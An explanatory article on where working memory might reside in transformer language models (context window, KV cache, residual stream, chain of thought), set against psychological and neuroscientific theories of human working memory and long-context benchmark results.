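# What working memory can mean inside a transformer language model

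## How a transformer produces text and where it holds information

Psychologists use the term working memory for a limited store in which a person briefly holds and works on information, for instance while adding two numbers without paper. AI researchers and companies have borrowed the term for several different parts of large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the models' internals, still describes the transformer as the dominant design.

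### Tokens, positions and layers

A transformer language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 37,000 entries in the English–German model of Vaswani and colleagues. Take this text:

> Ana has the key. Ana gives it to Ben. Ben gives it to Cara. Who has the key?

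If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the text has 22 tokens. A token's position is its place in the sequence, so "Cara" is at position 16 and the final question mark is at position 22. No sentence states the answer, so a reader has to follow the key through two handovers to find it. The only statement that contains the words "has the key" names the wrong person.

At each position, the model starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token there. The base model of 2017 used 512 numbers per vector and added a second vector that encodes the position, so that the network could use word order. In large models, each vector can have tens of thousands of numbers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

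The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there, and this running sum at one position is its residual stream. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, which gives

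$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. One run through all the layers, ending in these probabilities, is called a forward pass.

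### Attention and the generation loop

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. (This sort of key has nothing to do with Ana's.) For its output at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The better the two vectors match, the larger the number. The head divides these numbers by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, passes them through softmax to get weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to sum the values:

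$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\big)}.$$

A final matrix maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. At the question mark, a head's query might match the keys at the names of people who receive something, with weights of 0.9 for "Cara" and 0.1 for "Ben". The head would then add a mixture of nine parts "Cara" and one part "Ben" to position 22. These numbers are invented, but real heads mix information in the same way. Attention returns a mixture from all the positions the head can attend to, and this mixture resembles a single stored item only when one weight is close to 1.

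A forward pass produces probabilities for only the next token. To generate a longer text, the software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on compact representations of long documents, divides this process into two phases, one in which the model processes the whole prompt and one in which it generates the response token by token. In the second phase, the model keeps the keys and values of earlier positions in the key-value cache (KV cache) instead of recomputing them. Each new forward pass computes only the newest position and attends over the stored vectors. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) counts one full pass of this kind for every additional token, however trivial the token.

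All the matrices in these steps are part of the model's weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay the same for every text. The model uses them to compute vectors called activations (residual streams, queries, keys and values) anew for each text. The weights hold general knowledge, which is called parametric memory in Anthropic's tutorial *Parametric memory*. They can encode that a person who gives a thing away no longer has it, but not that Cara has this key, because that fact exists only in the 22 tokens above.

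Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, discussed the same contrast with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel said that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights learned from 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.07 bits of weights per training token, while its KV cache grows by about 320 kilobytes per input token. (At 131,072 tokens, usually written as 128K, the cache takes about 42.9 gigabytes. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) gives the same figure for a model of this class.) Karpathy replied that knowledge in the weights is only a "hazy recollection" of the training documents, whereas the model has direct access to the text in its context. His point about access still holds, but Patel's ratio overstates the contrast because storage space is a poor measure of information. The model derives those 320 kilobytes only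 from the text and its own weights.

### The grid of positions and layers

A transformer's computation can be pictured as a grid, with positions as columns from left to right, layers as rows from bottom to top, and one residual-stream vector in each cell. Information can move through this grid by only two routes. It can go up a column, because each layer adds to the vector and passes on the sum, or from an earlier column to a later one through attention. Everything else in a layer works inside a single column. In hybrid models, attention is not the only route between columns. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on data flow in applications built on language models, notes that these models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information along the sequence.

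Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the question at positions 18 to 22 cannot affect the column above "Cara". The network either computes who holds the key by the end of the third sentence, before the question appears, or computes it while processing the question, using information in the earlier columns.

Attention also connects only cells in the same layer. In the example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head in layer 3 can read earlier positions only as they stood at layer 3. Suppose the column above "Cara" computes "Cara has the key" in layer 40. A head in layer 20 above the question mark cannot use that result, whether the model processes the two columns together, as in the first phase of generation, or finishes the "Cara" column first, as in the second. Either a head in a higher layer has to fetch the result,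 or the question mark's column has to compute it again in a lower layer. For the same reason, a running record that passes from position to position moves up at least one layer with each step, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) demonstrates.

Information from the upper layers gets back to the lower layers through the text. The top of each column of layers produces a token, which enters at the bottom of the next column, where every layer can work on it. The token carries much less information than the vector used to choose it. A choice among 37,000 tokens conveys at most about 15 bits, while even in 2017 the vector contained 512 numbers.

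Because any cell may already contain material from earlier columns, the network can hold a fact at some distance from the word that introduced it. DeLise and Cromelin tested this with five models. Each model processed a secret code and then filler text, while the software kept the cached vectors of only the latest 512 positions. The model then had to pick the code from four candidates, so guessing would score 25%. Just after the code's own vectors had left the cache, Meta's Muse Glimmer still scored 100% and Mistral 7B scored 97%, while the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, scored 32%. In the first two, at least, later columns had picked up the code through attention while it was still available. In a second version, which used a longer introductory phrase and tested up to ten positions past the edge, Muse Glimmer scored 96%, Mistral scored 89%, and both Qwen models were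 near chance. The tests covered only a short distance past the edge, and how well the relay worked clearly depended on the model.

### Four places for one answer

As the model gets ready to answer "Cara", the answer may exist only in the text, as three sentences from which the model computes it when the question comes. In that case the store is the context window, the sequence of tokens the model can draw on when it predicts the next one. Alternatively, the cached keys and values near position 16 might already encode that Cara is the current holder, ready for a head at a later position to use. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes retrieval of this general kind, in which one position's residual stream receives information and heads many layers further up recover it.

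The answer should also be in the residual stream at the question mark by the last layer, because the prediction comes from that vector. A model that reasons in writing may first produce a sentence such as "Ben got the key from Ana and passed it to Cara", and then take the name from that text. Such intermediate text is called chain of thought, or a scratchpad when it is used to store intermediate results.

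| Candidate | What it holds | For how long | What writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The tokens of the prompt and of the response so far | Until the software removes them or the conversation ends | The user, the software around the model, and the model's own output |
| KV cache | Keys and values of earlier positions, at every layer | As long as the software keeps them, normally at least until the response is complete | The forward pass, when it computes each position |
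| Residual stream at the current position | One vector: the starting vector plus all layer outputs so far | One forward pass | The attention part and the MLP of every layer |
| Chain of thought as a scratchpad | Intermediate results in the form of text | As long as that text stays in the context window | The model, one token per forward pass |

The rows overlap. Chain of thought is part of the context window, and its tokens have KV cache entries like any others. The model computes those entries from residual streams, which is why *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues that the cache contains no information of its own.

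### What authors have called working memory

Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* uses the phrase for the first row, calling the window a "working memory" for the model. The window holds up to a million tokens on the company's current models. In the conversation with Patel, Karpathy compared the KV cache to "a working memory". Moments later he said that whatever a user supplies as context is "directly in the working memory", so he seems to treat the cache and the window as much the same thing.

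The wording is weaker for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues wrote that its dimensions become "something like 'memory'", because information stays there unless a later layer deletes it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the stream as "a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to". Neither phrase includes the word "working", but both describe contents that stay available while other parts of the network operate on them.

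In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) instead treat the written reasoning as working memory, and they give the most explicit definition of the term. They define working memory as a storage system for intermediate results of reasoning that allows further reasoning and manipulation of what it stores. They argue from the layout of the grid that a long enough chain of serial steps runs out of layers and has to pass through the text. When a task is hard enough, a transformer must therefore use its written reasoning as "a form of working memory". Tracking a key through two handovers is not hard enough to require this. The argument also allows shorter computations to use some other store.

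Papers disagree even more about how much this working memory can hold than about where it is. *Echo State Transformer* (2025), which proposes adding a separate memory block, says that a transformer has no internal memory "per se", because it goes back to the entire sequence at each step. The same passage equates keeping the entire sequence with an "infinite" working memory. *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* tested transformers on texts in which a list of nouns occurred twice. The transformers predicted the list better the second time, in a pattern which indicated that they had retrieved both the nouns and their order. The conclusion describes "something akin to a working memory system" that operates across arbitrary delays.

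Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found much weaker performance. They gave models a stream that repeatedly assigned new values to the same labels, much as the key gets new holders, and asked for the latest value of each label. Accuracy fell towards zero as the number of updates grew, and most errors were earlier values, the equivalent of answering "Ben". They concluded that the models' working-memory-like capacity has a limit that the length of the context window does not reflect.

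Some of this disagreement comes from loose wording, but the candidates do behave differently. The word "Cara" stays in the context window whether or not any later computation uses it, whereas a vector that encodes "Cara" at the question mark's position lasts for a single forward pass. A person tracking the key mentally has to remember who holds it and update that from Ana to Ben to Cara. Does any part of a transformer do the same, or have authors given one name to several stores that each share only some features with human working memory?

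## Working memory in psychology

Psychologists have not settled on one meaning of the term either. Nelson Cowan, a leading working memory theorist, found nine definitions in use, which Stephan Lewandowsky summarises in the Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM?* (2016), a series of online posts. One of the nine refers to the design of computer programs that proved theorems in symbolic logic in the 1950s. AI researchers who speak of a model's working memory are therefore using a term that was used in computing before psychologists adopted it.

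### From a short-term store to a working system

George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram introduced the term *working memory* to psychology in 1960, when theorists had begun to compare the mind to a computer. They used it for the memory that keeps a plan available while a person carries it out. In 1968, Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin proposed a more definite structure, in which information passes through very brief sensory stores into a short-term store, and from there into long-term memory. The short-term store also served as a working memory, because people used it to rehearse material, choose a strategy and decide on a response. As *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* points out, this model already included both a temporary store and operations that work on its contents.

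*Developing the Concept of Working Memory* (Baddeley, 2021) describes patients whose abilities posed a problem for this model. Because of damage to the left side of the brain, they could repeat back only about two digits, while most adults can repeat around seven. Their short-term store was clearly impaired, yet they spoke normally, coped with everyday life and put new information into long-term memory. If all learning went through the short-term store and all thinking took place in it, they should have been severely disabled.

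Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch had no such patients to study, so they tried to produce the same deficit in healthy students by filling up their short-term memory. Participants heard and repeated back sequences of up to eight digits while they solved verbal reasoning problems, read prose for comprehension or learned lists of words. With eight digits, about as many as most people can hold, participants took about 50% longer to solve the reasoning problems than with none, but their error rate stayed at around 5%. If the short-term store also did the reasoning, their reasoning should have collapsed. Results on the other two tasks were much the same. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) reports little or no interference from loads well below the limit.

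People reasoned more slowly while holding digits in memory, so the two tasks must compete for something. But they still reasoned correctly when the digits filled their short-term store, so most of the reasoning must happen outside that store. In their 1974 chapter, Baddeley and Hitch concluded that the short-term store is only one part of a larger system, which also includes a limited capacity for attention and control. They called the whole system working memory to stress what it does rather than how much it holds.

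### Baddeley's components

The part that held the digits is now called the phonological loop. It consists of a store for speech sounds, whose contents fade quickly, and a process of silent rehearsal that refreshes them. Baddeley's main evidence for rehearsal was the word-length effect. In lists of five words, people recalled about 90% when the words had one syllable and about 50% when they had five syllables. The difference disappeared when people had to keep saying "the", which prevents rehearsal. The original explanation was that sounds fade within about two seconds, so long words fade before a person can rehearse them again. Hitch and colleagues admit that later experiments have cast doubt on the word-length effect and on fading with time. They now claim only that the loop has a small capacity, loses information rapidly and can be refreshed.

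A separate visuospatial sketchpad holds what things look like and where they are. Baddeley began to study it after he noticed himself weaving between lanes while driving, as he listened to an American football game and clearly pictured the field. In the laboratory, following a moving spot of light made people worse at remembering visual and spatial material but not at remembering words.

The third component, the central executive, directs attention. At first it was little more than a name for whatever the two stores could not do, and critics called it a homunculus, a little man in the head who does the actual thinking. Baddeley accepted the description but thought a homunculus useful as a reminder of what remained to be explained. He later filled in some of the detail from a model by Donald Norman and Tim Shallice, in which habits run most behaviour and a supervisory system steps in when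 habit fails. Patients with damage to the frontal lobes illustrate what happens without it. One of them, known as RJ, took a card-sorting test in which the correct rule changes from time to time. Of his 45 errors, 43 were repetitions of a response that no longer applied. (His other problems included severe amnesia, so Baddeley drew only limited conclusions from the case.)

In 2000, Baddeley added an episodic buffer, partly because two amnesic patients could repeat a short story immediately after hearing it. The story was far too long for the phonological loop, and the patients' long-term memory was too poor to have supplied it. The buffer holds combinations of information from different sources, so it depends on binding, which means linking an item to its attribute or role, such as a key to the person who has it. Baddeley expected binding to require the central executive, but his own experiments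 did not support this. A demanding second task harmed people's memory for coloured shapes no more than their memory for colours or shapes alone. However, counting backwards during a series of coloured shapes impaired memory for the earlier shapes, though not the last one, which suggests that people need attention to keep older combinations in memory.

### Activated memory and the control of attention

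Cowan's embedded-processes account has no separate stores for sounds and images. It treats working memory as the part of long-term memory that is currently active, together with a smaller part in the focus of attention. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* notes that Atkinson and Shiffrin had themselves allowed that their short-term store might be no more than activated long-term memory. Its author, Dennis Norris, thinks this idea cannot explain how people hold new information. A person may have long-standing memories of Cara and of a key, but activating both does not record that Cara has the key, so something has to store the new link. Cowan has accepted this, while suggesting that the mechanism belongs to learning in general. Norris (2019) replied that if Cowan specified his model in more detail, it would almost inevitably contain a recognisable short-term store.

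Cowan places the capacity limit in the focus of attention. Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven chunks, where a chunk is a group of elements remembered as one unit. The nine letters FBICIANSA are three chunks to someone who knows the abbreviations. Cowan's review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), treated Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and used a wide range of experiments to argue that the true limit is three to five chunks.

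The number depends on how psychologists measure it. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which Zhijian Chen and Cowan taught people pairs of words and then tested them on lists. When people had to recall the words in exactly the right order, they did about as well with four learned pairs as with eight single words, so the limit seemed to be eight words. When order did not matter, they did about as well with six pairs as with six single words, suggesting a limit of six chunks. When they could not rehearse, they recalled about three chunks, regardless of the length of the list or whether a chunk was one word or two. This last result is the best support for Cowan's limit, because rehearsal lets people remember more than they can hold at one moment.

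Randall Engle puts even more weight on attention. He sees working memory as mainly the ability to control attention, for instance by keeping out distracting information, and says much less about storage. His view was strongly influenced by how psychologists test people. Digit span is a simple span task, in which a person hears a short list and repeats it in order. In a complex span task, the person does something else between the items, such as deciding whether 8 + 3 = 13 is correct. In reading span, the best-known early version, people read a series of sentences aloud and then recalled the last word of each. Their scores correlated highly with scores on a test of reading comprehension and, in later studies, with reasoning.

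*What are the differences between long-term, short-term, and working memory?* (2008) finds that tasks that demand attention generally correlate well with cognitive ability, while routine tasks do not. Lewandowsky even says that working memory capacity accounts for half of the variation in people's IQ. These correlations make attention an obvious candidate for what high scorers have more of, but do not show that storage is unimportant. Later research found that some memory tasks with no added processing also measure working memory capacity.

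### Why so little fits

Almost everyone agrees that people can hold only a little at once. The dispute is over the reason, and visual memory provides a convenient case. Suppose a person sees $N$ coloured squares for a moment and then has to report the colour of one of them. According to slot theories, memory has a fixed number $K$ of slots, each of which holds one item precisely. The probability that the chosen square is in memory is then

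$$p = \min\!\left(1, \frac{K}{N}\right).$$

With four slots and six squares, the person knows the colour two times out of three and otherwise guesses. Resource theories have no maximum number of items. All six squares enter memory, but they share a fixed resource $J$, so each receives $J/N$ if the division is equal, where $N$ is the number of squares. The person remembers something about every square, but less precisely than if there had been two.

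One theory predicts guesses and the other predicts vague memories. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* explains that the debate has lasted two decades because a very imprecise memory can look like a guess when there are many items. Hitch and colleagues take no side. *Synaptic augmentation in a cortical circuit model reproduces serial dependence* refers to modelling work in which neural circuits have properties described by both theories, so the two may not be mutually exclusive.

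Interference theories explain the limits of working memory by how items affect one another. Similar memories compete when a person tries to retrieve one of them, or blur together because they share features. In an early experiment, Baddeley asked people to remember five words at a time. They got around 80% right when the words sounded different and 10% when they sounded alike, as "mat", "can" and "man" do. He took this as evidence that short-term memory stores sounds, but it also means that the number of items cannot fully explain the limits. Information learned earlier can also disturb the recall of similar, more recent information, which psychologists call proactive interference. This description fits fairly well the errors that Wang and Sun found when language models had to report the latest of many values.

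Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether the limit comes from storage or attention. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, most models in the 1960s and 1970s attributed it to the size of one or more short-term stores. Many models now attribute it to a limited supply of attention, which can keep only a few chunks active, although their supporters disagree about how to define and measure that supply.

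### How the brain keeps the contents

For a long time, neuroscientists thought the brain holds an item in memory after it has gone from view because neurons keep firing. In 1971, Joaquin Fuster and Garrett Alexander recorded from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, during a short-term memory task. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Based on Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* reports that some neurons fired faster during the delay, when there was nothing to see, than between trials. Other researchers then found neurons whose firing depended on which cue an animal was remembering. *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* still calls persistent firing the dominant model.

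The firing also predicts behaviour. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* notes that errors are more likely on trials where the firing is weaker, and other experiments lowered accuracy by suppressing it. This is good evidence that the firing matters, but not that it stores the memory. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* suggests that the firing may reflect attention to the most relevant item, which would help an animal respond but would not be strictly necessary for remembering.

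In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo and colleagues proposed that temporarily strengthened connections between neurons could hold an item in working memory. A cue makes a group of neurons fire, which strengthens the connections between them for a while. During that time, the neurons can stop firing without losing the information. When a later signal reaches the whole network equally, the strengthened group responds differently from the other neurons, and the memory becomes active again. Mark Stokes developed the idea in 2015 under the name activity-silent working memory, which covers any short-term storage in temporary changes of connection strength, without continuous firing.

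A silent memory should be undetectable in brain activity until something reactivates it, and several experiments have found this. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* lists studies in which an irrelevant picture or a magnetic pulse to the head, delivered during the delay, made the remembered item decodable from brain activity again. In the paper's own experiment, people had to remember the position of a square. Brain activity related to the square came and went during the delay, even when they had seen it clearly. When they had not consciously seen it, the activity disappeared after about a second, and the paper argues that short-lived changes in the connections between neurons kept the information.

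Persistent firing has not been refuted, and the brain may well use both firing and changes in connections to hold memories. In the circuit model above, firing holds the current item and also changes the connections, which then bias the next trial. *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory* presents a model of the monkey cortex that keeps firing at medium dopamine levels. At low and high levels it falls silent, but a neutral stimulus can briefly revive the memory. Both models are simulations, so they show only that the two mechanisms can coexist.

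### Five criteria and how to test them

Psychologists agree on a good deal despite their arguments. Klaus Oberauer, in another post for the Psychonomic Society, sees a consensus about the phenomena behind the nine definitions. Hitch and colleagues cite an analysis that found five features in all the main theories: limited capacity, a combination of processing and storage, a central role for attention, rapid forgetting of unattended information, and help or interference from long-term memory.

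The first four of these features give five criteria for working memory. Rapid forgetting gives two, because it implies that the contents are temporary and that something has to keep them available. The influence of long-term memory is a poor test for a language model because the model's weights affect everything it computes.

Each criterion can be read functionally, as being only about what a system does, or more strictly, as also requiring the system to do it the way a brain does. Candice Morey, in her post for the Psychonomic Society, wants psychologists to describe working memory with as few theoretical assumptions as possible, which is a good reason to start with the functional reading.

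| Criterion | Functional test | What a reading tied to the brain adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary holding | Present a new fact and then a delay. The system can still use the fact for the current task, and does not keep it permanently. | Storage in neural firing or in short-lived changes of connections, lasting seconds unless something renews it |
| Limited capacity | Increase the number of separate items without making the material longer. Performance falls. | A limit of about three to five chunks, caused by the way neurons represent several items at once |
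| Active maintenance | Stop the process that is supposed to keep an item available, and change nothing else. The item is lost. | Firing throughout the delay, or repeated reactivation of a silent trace |
| Manipulation | Ask for something the input does not contain, such as a list in reverse order. The system works it out from what it holds and can use the result in a further step. | Work by an executive with limited attention, which slows down or makes errors when a second task competes for it |
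| Control | Keep the items the same and change the goal. The system now keeps, favours or discards different items. | Direction of attention by networks that include the prefrontal cortex |

Manipulation includes updating, which means replacing a held value with a new one so that the old value no longer guides behaviour. Psychologists test updating with the n-back task, in which people compare each item with the one $n$ places earlier.

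Active maintenance is the most contested criterion. If Mongillo and Stokes are right, human working memory would fail a test that required continuous activity, so it would be unreasonable to hold a machine to it. A fair test can require only that an item disappears when nothing renews it. Even this test has problems. Morey and Cowan compare three processes that may help to maintain memories (consolidation, refreshing and removal) and find that theorists disagree about how each works. In the experiment with coloured shapes, counting backwards did not impair memory for the most recent item, so people can apparently hold one item briefly without much effort.

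Psychologists disagree much less about whether working memory has a capacity limit than about the limit's size or cause. A language model could therefore have working memory even if it tracked twelve items rather than four. The kind of limit is more informative than the number. Errors that appear suddenly beyond a certain number of items suggest a fixed set of slots, a gradual loss of precision suggests a shared resource, and errors that depend on how similar the items are suggest interference.

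Psychologists differ on whether working memory must manipulate what it holds. *What are the differences between long-term, short-term, and working memory?* gives three definitions. One is short-term memory applied to cognitive tasks, which a store could satisfy even if another system did the processing. Another requires a system that manipulates what it holds, and the third requires the use of attention to manage what is held. Because "short-term memory" already means plain storage, it makes sense to require more than storage before calling something working memory.

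Psychologists disagree about what controls working memory. Robert Logie has proposed replacing the central executive with many distributed processes, while Hitch and colleagues consider this premature. People can clearly adjust what they hold, though. When Hitch and colleagues offered a larger reward for remembering the first item of a series, people remembered that item better and the others worse, and the total remembered stayed the same. Researchers can give a machine the same kind of test even if it has no central executive.

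The list leaves out conscious awareness because it would be of little use as a criterion for machines. Nobody knows how to test for it in them, and the experiment with the unseen square suggests that even people can hold information briefly without being aware of it. Baddeley, however, assumed that people are aware of what is in the episodic buffer, and global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, makes a similar connection.

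Psychologists also disagree about the details of temporary holding, which looks like the easiest criterion to meet. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives the duration of short-term memory as about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal, and leaves open whether the loss comes from decay or interference. Cowan and Norris disagree about whether there is a separate store at all. A machine therefore doesn't need a separate store, and what it holds doesn't need to fade with time. But it does have to hold the information itself, because in all these experiments the digits, words or squares were gone by the time people had to use them. Someone who reads a phone number off a sheet of paper while dialling has not remembered it.

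## The context window

The text in a transformer's context window is like a phone number written on a sheet of paper. Anthropic counts the model's response as part of the window, so input and output share one limit. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for each of the company's four latest models, and Google's *Long context* lists 1 million or more for many Gemini models. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

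### What sets the length

The equations of a transformer set no maximum context length. The sum in the attention formula can run over any number of positions, so the limit comes from how developers build and train a model and from the machines that run it.

In some older models, the position encoding sets a hard limit on the context window. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, adds a learned vector to each token according to its position, and it has vectors for only 1,024 positions. Many newer models instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position and can be computed for any position. But a model trained only on short sequences usually handles distant tokens badly, because its training didn't include the angles between them. Developers therefore adjust the rotation and train the model further on longer texts.

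*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that a longer training window helped only up to an intermediate length. Beyond that, models predicted text less well and were less accurate on questions they had to answer from their weights alone. As a rough rule, performance levelled off or began to fall once the training window was ten to a hundred times as long as the average test text.

Hardware affects how long the context window can be because attention compares each token with itself and with every earlier token. For $n$ tokens, each head makes $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons, which is 253 for the 22 tokens about Ana's key and about 500 billion for a million tokens. Google's *What is a long context window?*, written when Gemini 1.5 was new, described processing 10 million tokens at once as close to the "thermal limit" of the company's chips. Long prompts can also raise the price per token. OpenAI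 charges twice the normal input price for the whole request when a prompt to Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens.

### How a model reaches the text, and how text leaves

Attention reaches every token in the window directly, though in some models certain layers attend only to nearby positions while others cover the whole window. A head can give most of its weight to a word 900,000 tokens back in the same operation it would use for the previous word. It finds the word by matching its query against the keys, which computer scientists call access by content, so it needs no record of where the word is.

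Nothing in the window fades merely because time passes. If a user leaves a conversation for a week, the model then works with the same tokens and computes the same probabilities as it would have after a second. The amount of other text does matter, because softmax makes all positions compete for weights that add up to 1. Suppose that the right position scores $s$ higher than each of $n$ other positions, after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Its weight is then

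$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n}.$$

With $s = 10$, the weight is about 0.96 among 1,000 other positions but only 0.02 among a million. The head can make up for this with a sharper match. Raising $s$ to 16 brings the weight among a million back to about 0.90. Real scores are much less uniform, but the calculation illustrates how a token can stay in the window and have almost no influence.

Text leaves the context window only when the surrounding software removes or replaces it. With Anthropic's API, generation stops when the window is full, while chat applications may drop the oldest text. The software can also clear old tool results or replace the early part of a conversation with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. If the program then runs the model on the shortened text alone, the model has no access to anything the summary omits, even if that text was available for the previous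 response.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that summaries lose detail, such as why an attempted repair to a program failed. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows. This gives the model some influence over what it will have available later, but only with the help of outside software. Some Claude models also depend on software for a count of the tokens left in the window, which they receive as a line of text after each tool use. Without it, they would have to estimate the number.

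### Verbatim recall in early transformers

In 2022, Kristijan Armeni, Christopher Honey and Tal Linzen measured how exactly a model can use earlier words. In the short stories they wrote for *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Mary writes down a list of nouns before a meeting, has a coffee afterwards and reads the list again. The second list was either identical to the first, in a different order, or new. For each noun, the researchers calculated the surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to that noun. A noun with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. They then expressed the average for the second list as a percentage of the average for the first, leaving out the first noun of each:

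$$\text{repeat surprisal} = \frac{\bar{s}(L_2)}{\bar{s}(L_1)} \times 100.$$

A model that doesn't use the first list should score about 100%. With ten unrelated nouns, GPT-2 scored 2% when the second list was identical, 58% when the order had changed and 96% when the nouns were new, so it had clearly retrieved both the words and their order. People remember less of a list as it gets longer, but GPT-2 did about equally well with three nouns and with ten. Its scores also changed little whether 26 or 435 tokens separated the lists.

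The researchers compared the transformers with an LSTM, an older kind of network that condenses the preceding text into a fixed-size state, which it updates at every word. With 26 tokens between the lists, the LSTM's surprisal fell only when both lists came from the same category, such as birds, and then by only about 5%. The order of the nouns made no difference. The LSTM seems to have retained the topic of the list but not the individual words.

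However, a transformer also has to learn to use the words in its window. The score of one with random weights stayed at 100%, and that of one with GPT-2's design but a smaller training collection fell only to 88%. When the researchers shuffled the matrices that produce GPT-2's queries and keys, its score for ten related nouns rose from 3% to 90%. The experiment is good evidence for exact retrieval through learned attention, but it hardly supports the paper's claim about "arbitrary delays", because even the longest gap filled less than half of GPT-2's window. Current windows are about a thousand times longer.

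### Nominal and usable length

The nominal length of a context window is the maximum number of tokens the model accepts. The usable length is the longest input with which the model still does a particular task well enough, so it varies with the task and the accuracy the user needs. In the best-known test, the needle in a haystack, the model has to find one fact hidden in a long text. The cloud edition of Google's *Long context* claims more than 99% retrieval for Gemini's million-token window. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) consider many long-context tests too easy or too unreliable to reveal where models fail.

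A harder test, MRCR, gives the model a long conversation in which a user has asked for various poems and essays, and the model must reproduce the one that matches a particular request. In the version with eight needles, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. For someone who needs 90% on this test, Sol's usable length is therefore well short of a million tokens. Astra scored 100% and 96.3% on the same ranges. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" a persistent problem with long inputs, though he had not yet tried the model. These results come from OpenAI and cover only one type of retrieval.

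Other tasks suffer at much shorter lengths. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents. When the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights lost 28.3 points, while one model lost none. When asked about things that did not appear in the documents, Llama invented answers in 42% of cases at the shorter length and 54% at the longer one. More text can evidently make it harder for a model to detect that an answer is missing.

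Longer inputs may also lower a model's performance even when it can retrieve all the relevant information. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports this effect even after the researchers had removed every distraction. Shortening the input reduced the loss. The study covered five models and four tasks, but the researchers did not check retrieval in the three closed models, which sometimes refused to recite evidence from a long input.

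Jain and Velingker kept the length at about 128,000 tokens and made the task harder. In one version, models received a list of random strings and had to find five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order. Several models did well on the simplest tasks, but accuracy fell sharply with complications such as decoys, runs of strings with a single pair out of order. The models tested included GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which all now have successors, so the results may not reflect how hard the tasks are for current models. Realistic material can also be hard. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), which asks questions about online discussions, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0% with the full context and 66.7% when it first reasoned in writing. It is unclear from those scores alone how much of the difficulty comes from length and how much from following an argument among many people.

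### The comparison with RAM

People often compare the context window to RAM, the memory in which a computer keeps the data it is working on. Both are finite, and both must be loaded for each task. The weights are more like the computer's disk, which keeps its contents when the power goes off, while RAM loses them. Astra searches earlier windows much as an operating system fetches data from disk when a program needs it.

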